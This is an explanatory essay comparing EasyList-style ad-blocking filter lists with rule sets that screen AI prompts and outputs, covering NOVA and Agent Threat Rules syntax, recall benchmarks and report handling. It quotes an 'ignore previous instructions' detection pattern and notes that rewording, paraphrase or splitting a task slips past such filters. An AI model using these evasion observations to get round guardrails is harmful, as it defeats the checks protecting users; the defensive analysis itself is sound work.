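# Ad-blocking filter lists as a precedent for maintaining lists of unsafe AI requests and outputs

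## How ad-blocking lists work, and what an AI counterpart looks like

An ad blocker is a program, usually a browser extension, that keeps advertisements off the web pages its user visits. Most ad blockers work from a filter list, a plain text file of rules for what to block, hide or leave alone. The most popular list, EasyList, began in 2005. Volunteers have kept it current ever since, as advertisers have changed their web addresses and page code to get around it.

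Companies that build products on AI language models now also keep lists of words and patterns that mark a request to the model, or its response, as unsafe. Much of the upkeep resembles that of ad-blocking lists, since someone has to write the rules, handle complaints, undo mistakes, send out updates and remove rules that no longer work. A brief search found no earlier comparison of the two kinds of list. The closest published work, *Agentic AI* (2026), draws on the history of ad blocking to discuss AI agents rather than lists of unsafe text.

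### From the list to the page

*Understanding Regional Filter Lists* (Böttger, Demir and colleagues, 2025) explains that a filter list usually has one rule, or entry, per line, and that common lists run to tens of thousands of lines. The blocker downloads the file, parses it, loads it into memory and then consults the rules constantly. The Brave browser checks them for every network request and every piece of content on every site, according to *Using FlatBuffers to reduce memory usage in adblock-rust*.

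Take a visit to cnn.com, the example that Lukic and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Privacy vs. Profit*, use. The browser sends requests to CNN's own servers (the first party) and to servers of CNN's partners (third parties), which typically supply the ads and the trackers. Before a request goes out, the blocker compares its address with the network rules on the list. The simplest network rule names a domain:

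`||example.com^`

The two bars tie the rule to the start of a domain name. The caret marks where the name must end, so the rule does not also match a longer name with the same beginning. When an address matches, the browser does not send the request, so the ad does not load.

A match is not final, though, because the blocker also looks for an exception, an entry that cancels a block. Exceptions begin with two at-signs. A 2022 edit to the exception list of the ad blocker Adblock Plus, Omelyanchuk (2022), in *Modified filters for AAX ads*, shows a block and an exception for the same server on neighbouring lines:

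```
||aaxdetect.com/pxext.gif
@@||aaxdetect.com/pxusr.gif
```

The first line blocks one image, and the second allows another, even if a broader rule would block everything from its server. Lists need such exceptions because blocking sometimes breaks a site's normal functions, as Digiday reported in an article on EasyList. For example, a rule may block ordinary page code because the developer used a word that the rule treats as a sign of an ad.

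Some ads get past the network rules because they come from the same place as the page itself. For these there are element-hiding rules, which apply as the browser draws the page:

`missoulian.com###PG_fb`

This rule comes from an old version of EasyList. The part before the first two hash signs limits the rule to the website of the *Missoulian*, a newspaper in Montana. The rest, `#PG_fb`, tells the blocker to hide the page element with that identifier. Without a domain in front, the rule would apply on every site. Researchers can use the same process to find ads. *Paid to Look Like Truth*, a 2026 study of paid articles in news outlets, checked the addresses from each page against the network rules, then checked every element on the page against the hiding rules, and applied the exceptions throughout.

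Hiding an element is less effective than blocking it. *Who Filters the Filters*, a 2020 study of EasyList by Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, points out that browsers still fetch nearly all hidden elements, so the user sees a cleaner page but saves no data and gains no privacy. Tools that filter domain names before the browser is involved can block a whole domain, but they cannot block a single address on it or hide page elements. Peter Lowe's list, which serves such tools, is older than EasyList. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, dates Lowe's list to 1997.

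Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks*, put the combined effect of blocks and exceptions into a formula. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be the sets of page elements that the various blocks match, and E₁, E₂ and so on the sets that the exceptions match. What disappears from the page is then

Blocked = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) − (E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ …)

Their toy example has a page with six elements, of which the first three are ads. One blocking rule matches elements 1, 2 and 5, a second matches element 3, and an exception protects element 6. The blocker therefore removes elements 1, 2, 3 and 5. Element 5 is legitimate, so removing it is a wrong block (a false positive). The editors add an exception for element 5, so the blocker removes only the three ads. An ad that no rule catches is a miss (a false negative).

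Because the formula subtracts exceptions last, however specific the blocking entries are, a careless exception can let through ads that a dozen good entries had been blocking.

### EasyList's growth and reach

Rick Petnel, known online as rick752, started EasyList in spring 2005. By EasyList's own account, he wanted a list that was "simple, effective, easy to understand [and] easy to edit". He meant it for Adblock, an extension that its owner had practically abandoned, and later for its successor, Adblock Plus. In April 2006 a new version of Adblock Plus began to process large lists of simple rules faster than regular expressions, a more powerful but harder-to-read way to describe text patterns. This helped EasyList, whose entries were simple, and it became the extension's top recommendation. In November 2006 the project moved its rules against invisible trackers into a separate list, now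 called EasyPrivacy. By January 2009 EasyList had about four million users.

Petnel died in April 2009, and the German companion list's author took over. On 17 May 2013, after several months of manual work, EasyList merged with Fanboy's List, another popular filter list. The pseudonymous maintainer of Fanboy's List then became EasyList's main author. Alrizah and colleagues date the merger to 2011, but the project's own date looks right because Snyder and colleagues found a sharp jump in the list's size in 2013.

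Apart from that jump the growth was close to linear. Alrizah and colleagues counted 3,250 entries in November 2009 and more than 73,000 in December 2018. Snyder and colleagues, who counted slightly differently, found 71,217 in February 2019, in these proportions:

| Type of entry | What it does | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network rule | Stops a request before the browser sends it | 33,703 | 47.3% |
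| Element-hiding rule | Hides part of a page | 31,389 | 44.1% |
| Exception | Cancels a block | 6,125 | 8.6% |

So roughly one entry in twelve existed only to hold other entries back.

There seems to be no published count of EasyList's rules for 2026. Lukic and Papadopoulos describe 30,000 rules as less than half of the list, which puts the total above 60,000. In *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026), Böttger, Khouja and colleagues wrote 181 new rules and put them at about 0.2% of the May 2025 list. That implies about 90,000 entries, but because of rounding the total could be anywhere from 72,000 to 121,000. Brave says it ships roughly 100,000 filters by default, but that figure covers all its lists together. EasyList is probably somewhat larger than it was in 2019, but these figures don't support a more precise estimate.

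Most people who use EasyList have it because their browser or ad blocker uses it by default. eyeo's *Understanding EasyList*, from the company behind Adblock Plus, lists uBlock Origin, AdBlock, Adblock Plus, Brave and Opera among the products that do this. Alrizah and colleagues found more than 173 million active devices with extensions of this kind in Firefox and Chrome in the first week of January 2019. Google's Chrome also used patterns based on EasyList to block ads on sites that failed an industry standard for acceptable advertising. The wider market has grown since then, and eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) estimates that 1.1 billion people used ad blocking at the end of 2025. This is a company figure and covers every kind of tool, from browsers to network services. It is unknown how many of those people rely on EasyList, but a single bad entry can affect a very large number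 of them.

### What an AI list contains

On the AI side, a prompt is the text a user sends to a language model, and an output is the text the model returns. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model comply anyway. Because jailbreaks sometimes work, many developers add a guardrail, a separate filter that screens prompts or outputs.

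Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, describe the arrangement formally. The guardrail inspects a text and returns either "allow" or "block". On "block", the user gets a stock refusal in place of the model's answer. If P is the prompt and R the response, an attack on a guardrail that reads prompts succeeds when

Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R) = harmful

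An attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets the prompt through and the model then answers it. For a guardrail that reads outputs, R replaces P in the first condition. Wang and colleagues measure the share of attacks that a guardrail lets through and the share of harmless requests that it stops. These are the same two errors as misses and wrong blocks in ad blocking, and maintainers of an AI list need to count both for the same reason that EasyList's maintainers do.

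Some guardrails match text against fixed rules or patterns, much as an ad blocker does. Others use a classifier, a model trained to sort text into classes such as harmful and harmless, or have a second language model judge the text. Only pattern matching uses a list like EasyList, but classifiers also depend on a list, because someone has to collect the examples that developers use to train and test them.

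Screening prompts and screening outputs differ roughly as network rules differ from hiding rules. A guardrail that blocks a prompt saves the cost of running the model, which Wang and colleagues count among its advantages. One that blocks an output acts after the model has done the work. But the parallel fails on the harm. A hidden ad has usually reached the user's computer already, and may have tracked the user on the way. A chatbot's harmful answer does no damage if nobody gets to read it, so output screening is a much better remedy for AI text than hiding is for ads. (This does not hold for an AI agent that sends messages or runs code as it goes, where the damage may come before any final text.)

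Request entries describe ways of asking, while output entries describe content the AI must not return. Some of the jailbreaks in Wang and colleagues' survey disguise the purpose of a request, and others spread a harmful task over several milder questions. A list of known bad requests may contain nothing similar to either. A disguised request still has to produce a recognisably harmful answer to be useful, so an output list may catch it, but when a task is split up, even the separate answers may look mild. Request lists can also block legitimate questions. A nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal uses much the same words as a person with bad intentions, and an entry that matches those words will block both.

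Three kinds of AI list are in use. The first is the developer's own list of blocked terms. *Custom Blocklists with Azure Content Safety*, a tutorial for Microsoft's moderation service, shows how to create a list and add words or phrases to it, using teenage slang as the example. The software company Kong offers a plugin that checks every user message against allow or deny lists, which developers write as regular expressions. Each list belongs to one product and can be kept private.

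Community rule sets are closer to EasyList. Projects such as Agent Threat Rules and NOVA publish detection rules that many developers can load into their own systems.

The third kind is the shared collection of reported prompts. Wang and colleagues mention JailbreakHub, which gathers jailbreak prompts from many contributors. *Awesome Prompt Injection Defense*, an index by the developer mukundakatta, lists several more collections as data for testing detectors, including a hand-picked set of 74 examples in nine categories and a set of real attacks from an online game. Some of these concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. The collections resemble the user reports behind an ad-blocking list more than the list itself, because someone still has to turn the examples into entries or train a classifier on them.

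EasyList now publishes *Anti AI Suggestions*, an ordinary filter list that hides AI features on web pages, such as a box of automatic answers on the travel site Agoda. Despite the list's title, its rules do not depend on what an AI model writes.

### An ad has an address, a harmful text does not

The main difference between the two problems is that an ad usually comes from an address that an editor can put on a list. One entry then blocks everything from that server, whatever the ads look like. To get around the entry, the advertiser has to move to another address or change how the site delivers the ad, and either takes some effort.

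A harmful request has no web address that a filter could block. It arrives through the same text box as harmless requests, so a filter has to rely on its wording, which the writer can easily change. Outputs pose the same problem because a model can phrase one dangerous instruction in countless ways. A provider can ban the account behind a request, but that doesn't stop another account from sending the same text.

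A proposal for AI guardrails in the web publishing system Drupal describes regular expressions as reliable for detecting program code that a user has inserted into a prompt, because code has a fixed structure. It says they cannot reliably keep up with new phrasings of jailbreaks, and recommends using an AI model to classify the intent of the text instead. This is one project's design note and includes no measurements, but it seems right that fixed patterns suit text whose form an attacker cannot freely change.

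The contrast with ads has become less sharp, because part of the advertising industry has been moving away from addresses that can be listed. Some websites now run tracking through their own domains. Böttger, Khouja and colleagues note that a fixed list cannot cover these domains because they differ from site to site, and they found signs of such techniques on over 54% of the sites they analysed. List editors have responded with rules that match other parts of the address. *SST-Guard* (2026) tested the EasyPrivacy list against one common form, Google Analytics run through a site's own server, and the list blocked 93.5% of the requests. Nearly all of those blocks depended on a few rules that assume the standard settings. The list missed requests from sites that had customised the path or encoded the data, and it blocked nothing on 166 domains.

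That result is probably the closest ad-blocking parallel to a list of harmful prompts. The entries work well against people who use a tool unchanged, which for AI means copying a known jailbreak word for word, but poorly against anyone who alters it.

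## Choosing what each entry should match

An editor who adds an entry to a filter list has to decide how much it should match. An entry for a single image file will almost never block anything by mistake, but it stops working when the advertiser renames the file. An entry for every address with a folder called "ad" may last for years, but it will also block some pictures that aren't ads. People who write entries for AI prompts face the same choice.

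### What an ad entry can match

The first four of these entries are examples from Snyder and colleagues' study of EasyList, and the fifth is the hiding rule for the *Missoulian*:

```
||betrad.com^$third-party
||turner.com^*/ads/
/images/ad/*
_160x600_
missoulian.com###PG_fb
```

The first entry matches a domain, but the option after the dollar sign means it does not apply when people visit betrad.com itself. Such an entry covers a very broad range of content from only one server, so it suits a company that only advertises or tracks.

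The second adds a path, so it blocks a request to turner.com only if the address also contains a folder called "ads". This is safer when one server delivers both ads and content readers want, but the owner can escape it by either renaming the folder or moving to a new domain.

The third entry has no domain, so its keyword applies on every website. It will block ads from advertisers the editors have never heard of. It would also block a travel site's photos of Andorra if the site sorted its pictures by country code, because Andorra's code is "ad". The fourth entry also applies on every website, but it matches the dimensions of a standard banner, which some advertisers put in their file names.

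The last entry matches a page element by its name. The name `PG_fb` is so unusual that the entry would probably do no harm even without the domain in front. An entry for "banner" would need the domain, because many sites give that name to the strip that holds their own title.

### A broad entry that lasted

In September 2010 EasyList's editors added this entry:

`.com/ads/$image,object,subdocument`

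The entry was still matching eight years later. In 2018, Snyder and colleagues visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days, opening each home page and up to three pages linked from it. The entry matched 748,330 times across about 3.26 million page loads, or roughly once every 4.4 pages. Only 1.83% of the list's network rules and exceptions matched more than a thousand times during the study.

The words after the dollar sign limit the entry to images, plug-in objects and pages embedded in other pages. A reader can still open a page at example.com/ads/ directly, and scripts in that folder still load. The editors combined a loose pattern with a strict limit on content type, which often prevents wrong blocks better than a longer pattern does.

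The count shows that the entry still had something to match, but some of its matches may not have been ads, because the researchers recorded what EasyList would have blocked without checking each item. They picked this entry as an example because its count was so high, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical broad entry lasts.

Besides breadth, an entry's usefulness seems to depend on how hard it is to change what the entry matches. Snyder and colleagues attribute the heavy use of old entries partly to keywords such as "ads" and partly to popular domains such as doubleclick.net. An entry for doubleclick.net names a single domain, but a great many websites load ads from it, and moving them all would be a lot of work. A narrow AI entry lacks this protection because rewording a prompt takes almost no effort.

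### Four levels of breadth in an AI entry

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that must not give gambling tips. The table shows how four kinds of entry would handle five invented messages. The first two columns of results follow from the entries themselves, but the last two show expected results, because the actual ones depend on the models in use.

| Customer's message | Asks for a tip? | Exact phrase | Regular expression | Similar meaning | Model's judgement |
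| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give me a betting tip for Saturday. | Yes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Any betting tips for the weekend? | Yes | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Which horse should I put £20 on? | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Probably blocked | Blocked |
| I lost money on betting tips. Can you block gambling payments? | No | Allowed | Blocked | Probably blocked | Allowed |
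| Why does my statement show a casino hotel? | No | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on threshold | Allowed |

An **exact phrase** entry lists specific text, such as "give me a betting tip for Saturday". Agent Threat Rules' *pyATR*, a program that runs ATR entries, can require the whole message to equal the phrase, to start with it or merely to contain it. The last option still matches if the customer adds "please" at the end, but none of the three matches if the customer asks about Sunday instead.

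dogesec, a developer of threat-intelligence software, decided against storing harmful prompts in this form. An entry in STIX, a standard format for sharing data about threats, would have matched only the literal text of a prompt, which dogesec calls "a brittle string comparison". It stores NOVA rules instead.

**Regular expression.** The bank could write

`/\bbet(ting)?\b.*\btips?\b/i`

This matches "bet" or "betting" followed later in the line by "tip" or "tips", in upper or lower case. It blocks the first two messages, but also the fourth, which comes from a customer who wants help to stop gambling. That is probably the worst message for the bank to block. The question about the horse gets through because it contains neither word. The editor could add "horse" and "put … on", but each addition will also match more innocent messages.

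**Similar meaning.** Here the entry is a sample sentence, such as "asking which bet to place". A small language model turns the sample and the message into two lists of numbers, a and b, called embeddings, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The filter then calculates their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and the entry matches if the result reaches a threshold. skill-veil, a security scanner that can run NOVA rules, gives typical thresholds of 0.1 for a broad entry, 0.35 for a balanced one and 0.9 for a strict one. The editor can therefore change the breadth without touching the words. A threshold that works with one embedding model may be wrong for another, so a change of model can alter every entry of this kind at once.

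Similarity matching should help with the message about the horse, because the customer clearly means a bet. But it tends to detect a message's subject better than its purpose, so it may get the fourth message wrong, which is entirely about betting.

**Model's judgement.** The entry is now a question for a language model: "Does the customer want advice on which bet to place?" A capable model should get all five messages right, but the filter has to call the model for every message it checks, which adds delay and cost. The ATR plugin for ADK, Google's toolkit for building AI agents, instead compares text with fixed patterns and needs neither a model nor a network connection.

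An entry written as a question can also be too broad. "Is this message about gambling?" would stop at least four of the five messages, and possibly all of them. Someone at the bank still has to decide what counts as a tip. If a customer asks whether to buy shares in a betting company, the model can only apply the editor's definition.

### The parts of a NOVA rule

NOVA is an open-source system for matching prompts that lets one rule use all of these methods. Its creator, Thomas Roccia, modelled the syntax on YARA, a language that security analysts use to describe malware. The bank's rule could look like this:

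```
rule GamblingTips
{
    meta:
        description = "Customer asks what to bet on"

    keywords:
        $phrase = "give me a betting tip for Saturday"
        $words = /\bbet(ting)?\b.*\btips?\b/i

    semantics:
        $similar = "asking which bet to place" (0.35)

    llm:
        $judge = "Does the customer want advice on which bet to place?" (0.7)

    condition:
        (any of keywords.* or semantics.$similar) and llm.$judge
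}
```

The `meta` part can hold a description, an author and a severity for human readers, and has no effect on matching. The `keywords` part takes exact phrases and regular expressions, `semantics` takes sample sentences, each with a similarity threshold, and `llm` takes questions for a language model, each with the confidence the model must reach.

Only the `condition` decides whether the rule matches. It can join the other parts with "and", "or" and "not", or require any, all or a certain number of them. Each "or" broadens the rule and each "and" narrows it. The sample rule in Nova Hunting's public *Nova Rules Collection* uses "or" throughout, so one loose keyword is enough to trigger it. The bank's rule instead requires the model to confirm what the other parts find. A message from the customer who wants to block gambling payments would trigger the regular expression, but the model should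 then answer no, so the message would go through.

An editor could easily overlook a weakness in this design. NOVA rules run in other people's software, which may have no language model connected. In that case, skill-veil treats the `llm` part as false and still evaluates the rule. Because the bank's condition uses "and", it could then never be true, and the rule would stop nothing. With "or", the rule would still match on its keywords. skill-veil reports which parts it skipped, but someone has to read the report to notice the problem.

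The published rules are mostly sorted by type of attack, with files for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hidden characters. A few describe the habits of particular hacking groups, such as Forest Blizzard. Like EasyList entries for a single advertiser, these rules depend on one opponent keeping the same habits.

### The parts of an ATR entry

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) uses a more rigid format. Each entry is a file of labelled fields, including a permanent number, a title, a severity from "informational" to "critical" and a status. Software that follows the standard ignores entries marked draft or deprecated unless the user asks for them. Other fields link the entry to public catalogues of attacks, which helps users see what the list covers.

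The detection field holds the pattern. In the project's sample entry, against attempts to override an AI system's instructions, it is

`(?i)ignore (?:all )?previous instructions`

The first bracket makes the software ignore capitalization, and the second makes the word "all" optional, so the pattern matches two wordings. InnerWarden, which publishes another program for ATR entries, shows a pattern for the same purpose that also accepts "disregard" and a singular "instruction", but not the word "all", so each pattern catches wordings that the other misses. With regular expressions, the editor has to think of every variation in advance.

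An ATR entry also specifies where it applies, such as the user's message, the instructions an agent sends to a tool, or the text the tool returns, much as the `.com/ads/` entry applies only to images. A command that deletes files is normal in a programming question but much more suspicious in the output of a weather service, so an editor can use a broader pattern for that output than for user messages.

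Finally, each entry must come with examples it should match and examples it should not. The sample entry must not match a polite request to overlook a typing error in an earlier message, even though that request shares two words with the attack. An experimental entry needs at least one example of each kind, and a stable one at least five.

### How much ATR's patterns catch

ATR's maintainers test the whole list against outside collections of prompts and publish the results, including the bad ones. The table shows recall, the share of prompts in each set that at least one entry matched. They measured it on 23 May 2026, as reproduced on Socket's *agent-threat-rules* page, and again on 16 June 2026, as reported in a later edition of the Agent Threat Rules documentation.

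| Set of prompts | Size | What it contains | Recall in May | Recall in June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| garak, in-the-wild jailbreaks | 650 | Jailbreaks that people have shared | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| hackaprompt | 4,780 | Attempts from a prompt-hacking contest | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| garak, all families | 3,475 | 23 types of attack | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Plain harmful requests | 5.0% | 6.0% |
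| HarmBench | 400 | Plain harmful requests | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| AdvBench | 520 | Plain harmful requests | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | Altered and reworded prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | Prompt injections | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The same list therefore catches nearly everything or nothing, depending on the test. The two garak sets belong to a free tool for testing language models, which Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues introduced in *garak* (2024). The smaller set consists of jailbreaks that were already in circulation. ATR's documentation lists several families of these jailbreaks among the things its entries catch, so the editors very likely wrote entries with these prompts in mind. If so, the 98.0% measures how well the list catches known attacks and is weak evidence of how well it would catch new ones. The larger set includes attacks that use strange characters or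 encoded text, some of which the editors deliberately chose not to match.

The low figures for JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench mostly reflect ATR's scope. These sets consist of direct requests for harmful things, with no fake instructions, role play or attempts to override anything, so a list of attack patterns has nothing to match. ATR's maintainers leave such requests to the model's own training and to content moderation, and they expected these results.

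That is a fair defence of ATR, but plain requests for something dangerous are the most obvious thing a list of unsafe requests should stop, and ATR will miss at least 94% of the requests in each of these sets. To catch them, an editor would need entries that match the subject of a request, and those would also match the nurse's question about a lethal dose.

The documentation gives a different reason for PromptBench and PromptInject. It describes both as collections of paraphrased attacks, which regular expressions cannot match. This explanation is more convincing for PromptBench than for PromptInject. PromptBench began as a test of whether models cope with misspelled or reworded instructions for ordinary tasks, so some of its prompts may not be attacks. Derczynski and colleagues use PromptInject in garak as a source of prompt injections, which are exactly what ATR is meant to detect.

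Another result fits neither explanation. ATR reports 99.1% recall on 4,957 attempts by Anthropic's testers to get harmful answers from a model, although many requests in that collection are as plain as those in AdvBench. One guess is that some entries match the speaker labels in these transcripts rather than the requests. An editor who saw such a result should check which entries matched before quoting it.

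Adding entries made little difference. Between the two measurements the list grew from between 421 and 450 entries (the May documentation gives several totals) to 652, but no figure in the table rose by more than 3.6 points. Much of the growth came from entries for other threats, such as the theft of data from a conversation. The one clear fall, of about five prompts out of 650 on the in-the-wild jailbreaks, happened because the maintainers retired a single entry.

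An entry's own examples also don't predict how well the list will work. In Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, Adam Lin, the project's maintainer, points out that every entry in the tests with the weakest results had passed its own examples. An editor writes an entry and its examples with the same wording in mind, so the examples cannot reveal wordings the editor didn't think of.

An earlier Agent Threat Rules page, *Data, benchmarks, and honest limitations*, lists further gaps. All the patterns were then in English, so they missed attacks in Spanish or Arabic. (The list has since gained entries for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.) The software also checks each message separately, so it misses an attack that builds up over twenty messages. Some newer tools try to match the order of events instead. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a rule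 language for detecting attacks in which each of an agent's actions looks harmless and only the sequence is suspicious.

Even a list that used every method would have gaps. NIST, the US standards institute, has announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every prompt from an attacker who adapts. The proof does not establish how many attacks will succeed or how hard they are to find, and a better choice of entries can improve both.

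### What breadth costs

Since version 3.5.0, ATR users have been able to choose how much of the list to run. The strictest setting uses only stable entries and checks each match against the meaning of the text before blocking. In a test on about 65,000 harmless samples, this setting raised false alarms on roughly 0.24%, or about 160 samples. The default setting, which runs every entry the maintainers have not retired, raised false alarms on about 9%, or nearly 6,000. The documentation recommends the strict setting for automatic blocking and the default for advice and testing.

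The recall figures in the table come from running the whole list. Pairing the 97.2% with the 0.24% would be misleading, because no single setting achieves both. The strict setting catches fewer attacks, but the documentation does not report how many fewer, which is the figure a buyer would most need.

False-alarm rates also depend heavily on the harmless text in the test. On another set, which mixes attacks with harmless prompts, ATR's full list caught 63.6% of the attacks and wrongly matched 0.25% of the harmless prompts. The same entries raised alarms on 9% of the larger collection. ATR reports a false-alarm rate of zero for most of the other sets, but those sets contain no harmless text to match by mistake.

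### Entries for outputs

An output entry can be narrower than a prompt entry and still last longer, because even a disguised request needs a recognisable answer. The customer who asks about the horse never mentions betting, but a useful reply has to name a horse. The customer who wants to block gambling payments gets a reply about card settings. The bank may well find these two replies easier to tell apart than the two questions.

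garak contains simple entries of this kind, although it uses them to score tests rather than to protect users. It sends a model thousands of hostile prompts, and its detectors then search the answers for signs of success. For one family of jailbreaks they look for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken", because the prompt tells the model to announce its new role. This is cheap, but a model could quote the phrase while refusing, and another could comply without announcing anything. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors find one known problem each and do not carry over to new ones. For toxic or misleading text, garak uses trained classifiers.

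Its check for invented software is more durable. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages (ready-made pieces of software) that do not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and put malicious code there for the next person who follows the advice. garak's detector takes the package names from an answer and looks them up in a public register such as PyPI, the main one for Python. The register's operators keep its list of real packages current, so nobody has to list the invented ones, which would be impossible.

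This works because a package name, like a web address, either exists or does not. Few other parts of AI text can be checked as definitively as an ad's domain. But the check will wrongly flag a company's private packages, which are real but not in the public register. It will also pass an invented name once an attacker has registered it, which is when the name becomes dangerous.

### Developers' lists of blocked terms

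Many developers start with the simplest kind of entry, a word to match. The tutorial *Custom Blocklists with Azure Content Safety* suggests using Microsoft's service to block swear words, competitors' names or terms from a particular field. When a text contains a listed term, the service rejects it and reports which term matched, so the editor can see which entry caused a complaint.

The tutorial tests its list of teenage slang on *Anne of Green Gables*, a 1908 novel, and finds no matches. This confirms that the software runs, but a novel that old could hardly have contained the slang. A more useful test would use recent text in which the same words have ordinary meanings. For the bank, that would mean real questions about card payments, lottery winnings and casino hotels.

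A well-made list of terms can have very high recall. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model's training data, built one from 15,231 scientific papers. A language model picked out technical terms that rarely occur in general writing and then checked whether each term on its own pointed to a biological risk. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its uses came from those papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, and in two evaluations it caught 98% of the relevant documents.

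But only 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant in one evaluation, and 44% in the other. About half were harmless, even though the researchers had selected the terms with some care. This may be acceptable for training data, since the developer loses only some text when a paper is wrongly removed, and users don't notice. A chatbot that refused requests based on the same list would often turn away students and doctors. In a live product, such a list makes sense only as a first check, used to select messages for a slower and more careful one.

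## Handling reports and deciding who may edit

Even if editors choose carefully what each entry matches, the list will miss some ads and block some legitimate content. Editors cannot check every website, so they learn about most of these errors from user complaints.

### From a complaint to a changed list

During the nine years that Alrizah and colleagues studied, users could report errors to EasyList on a public forum or through a form built into many ad blockers. The forum had one section for ads that got through and another for content that was wrongly blocked. The form was easier to use, but senders got no reply until a few developers began answering by email in March 2018.

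Between November 2009 and December 2018, users started 23,240 forum topics that contained at least one report, or about seven a day. Of these, 17,968 were about misses and 5,272 about wrong blocks. These counts exclude reports from the built-in forms, which are not public.

An editor who accepted a report changed the list and usually replied with a link to the new version. The researchers used these links to measure how long corrections took. They counted a report only if the new version was later than the report and within a day of the editor's reply, which left 5,284 reports:

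| Who reported | Wrong blocks | Mean days to correct | Misses | Mean days to correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous guest | 530 | 2.37 | 853 | 1.80 |
| New member | 371 | 3.94 | 307 | 9.31 |
| Long-term member | 160 | 2.31 | 749 | 6.42 |
| Veteran with a strong record | 255 | 1.95 | 751 | 5.34 |
| Developer of an ad blocker | 83 | 1.80 | 99 | 16.30 |
| Editor of another list | 105 | 1.65 | 603 | 2.65 |
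| EasyList editor | 80 | 0.58 | 338 | 0.52 |

The study gives overall means of 2.09 days for wrong blocks and 6.05 days for misses. These are simple averages of the seven rows, so the 99 misses from developers count as much as the 853 from anonymous guests. Weighting every report in the table equally gives about 2.5 days for wrong blocks and 4.5 for misses. The editors were still faster with wrong blocks, but by about two days rather than four. The times varied widely, with standard deviations of 5 and 15 days, so a few corrections must have taken weeks.

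Reports from EasyList's own editors led to a correction in about half a day. Editors know what a report should contain and can often make the change themselves, so this figure is a poor guide to how long ordinary users can expect to wait.

The mean times are measured from when somebody reports the problem, and many wrong blocks had already lasted for weeks by then. The means also leave out every report that produced no result. About 21% of the topics about misses ended in a correction that the researchers could confirm, and the editors rejected another 21%. The outcome of the rest, nearly 60%, is unclear, although the editors probably fixed some of those problems without saying so. Of all the topics about misses, 29% got no reply.

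EasyList was therefore quick when it acted, but nobody knows how often it acted. The operator of an AI list could publish a short mean correction time while ignoring most complaints. A buyer should also ask how many reports the operator received, accepted, rejected and never answered.

### What a report form should ask for

Of the rejected reports about missed ads, 62.8% failed because the reporter had given too little detail about the site or the ad, or had not answered an editor's question. Another 15.4% concerned something that was not an ad or that the editors had already dealt with, and 8.3% were in the wrong section of the forum. The remaining 8.4% concerned ads inserted by adware, a malicious program on the user's own computer. Nearly all of the adware reports came from anonymous or new users, who had no reason to suspect their computer.

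A better form would have prevented many of these failures. It can require a web address and make the user choose between "an ad got through" and "something is missing". uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker with its own lists, tells users to switch off all other extensions and try again before reporting a problem. They must then copy in technical details that the blocker collects. The form also has a checkbox labelled "I did not answer truthfully", presumably to catch people who tick every box without reading.

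Site owners need a different form because they usually want the editors to remove an entry. EasyList's maintainers ask them to explain why their site should not be on the list, to identify the entry or change that caused the problem, and to check it against the list's requirements.

A form for an AI filter needs the same kinds of information, though the details differ:

| What the editor needs to know | Report about an ad blocker | Report about an AI filter |
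| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it happened | Address of the page | Product, model version, and whether the user was on a website, in an app or using another company's software |
| What went wrong | An ad appeared, or content vanished | A harmful answer appeared, or the filter stopped a harmless request |
| How to see it again | Screenshot and active filter lists | The conversation up to that point, and how often the same result occurred |
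| What else could explain it | Adware or another extension | Instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, or the model's own refusal |

The third row is harder for AI. An editor can usually reload a web page and see the same ad, but a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The conversation may also contain private details, so the form should let reporters remove them.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and, because laws differ between countries, where the user was. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

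But every extra question makes people more likely to give up. The forms in the comparison had between 7 and 53 fields. The researchers' form, also called FLARE-AI, requires six fields and shows up to 30, depending on earlier answers. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

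If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Possessing or sending such material may be a crime, even if it is meant as evidence. Only one of the 12 existing forms gave guidance on this. Ad-blocking lists offer no precedent here, because a screenshot of a banner ad is normally legal to send.

### Many reporters and few editors

More than 6,000 people had joined EasyList's forum when Snyder and colleagues studied the project, but five contributors had made 76.87% of the 93,858 changes in its history. Alrizah and colleagues counted only 27 editors in nine years. When Digiday published *'Just four dudes'*, four people, led by Ryan Brown, had the right to change the list.

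The same division of labour appears on GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts the list. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects, counted 398 issues (reports and requests) for EasyList, 89% of them from people who had never contributed to the project. Of 330 proposed changes to the files, 91% came from contributors. The 91% figure probably overstates how closed the project is, because newcomers count as contributors once the editors accept their first change.

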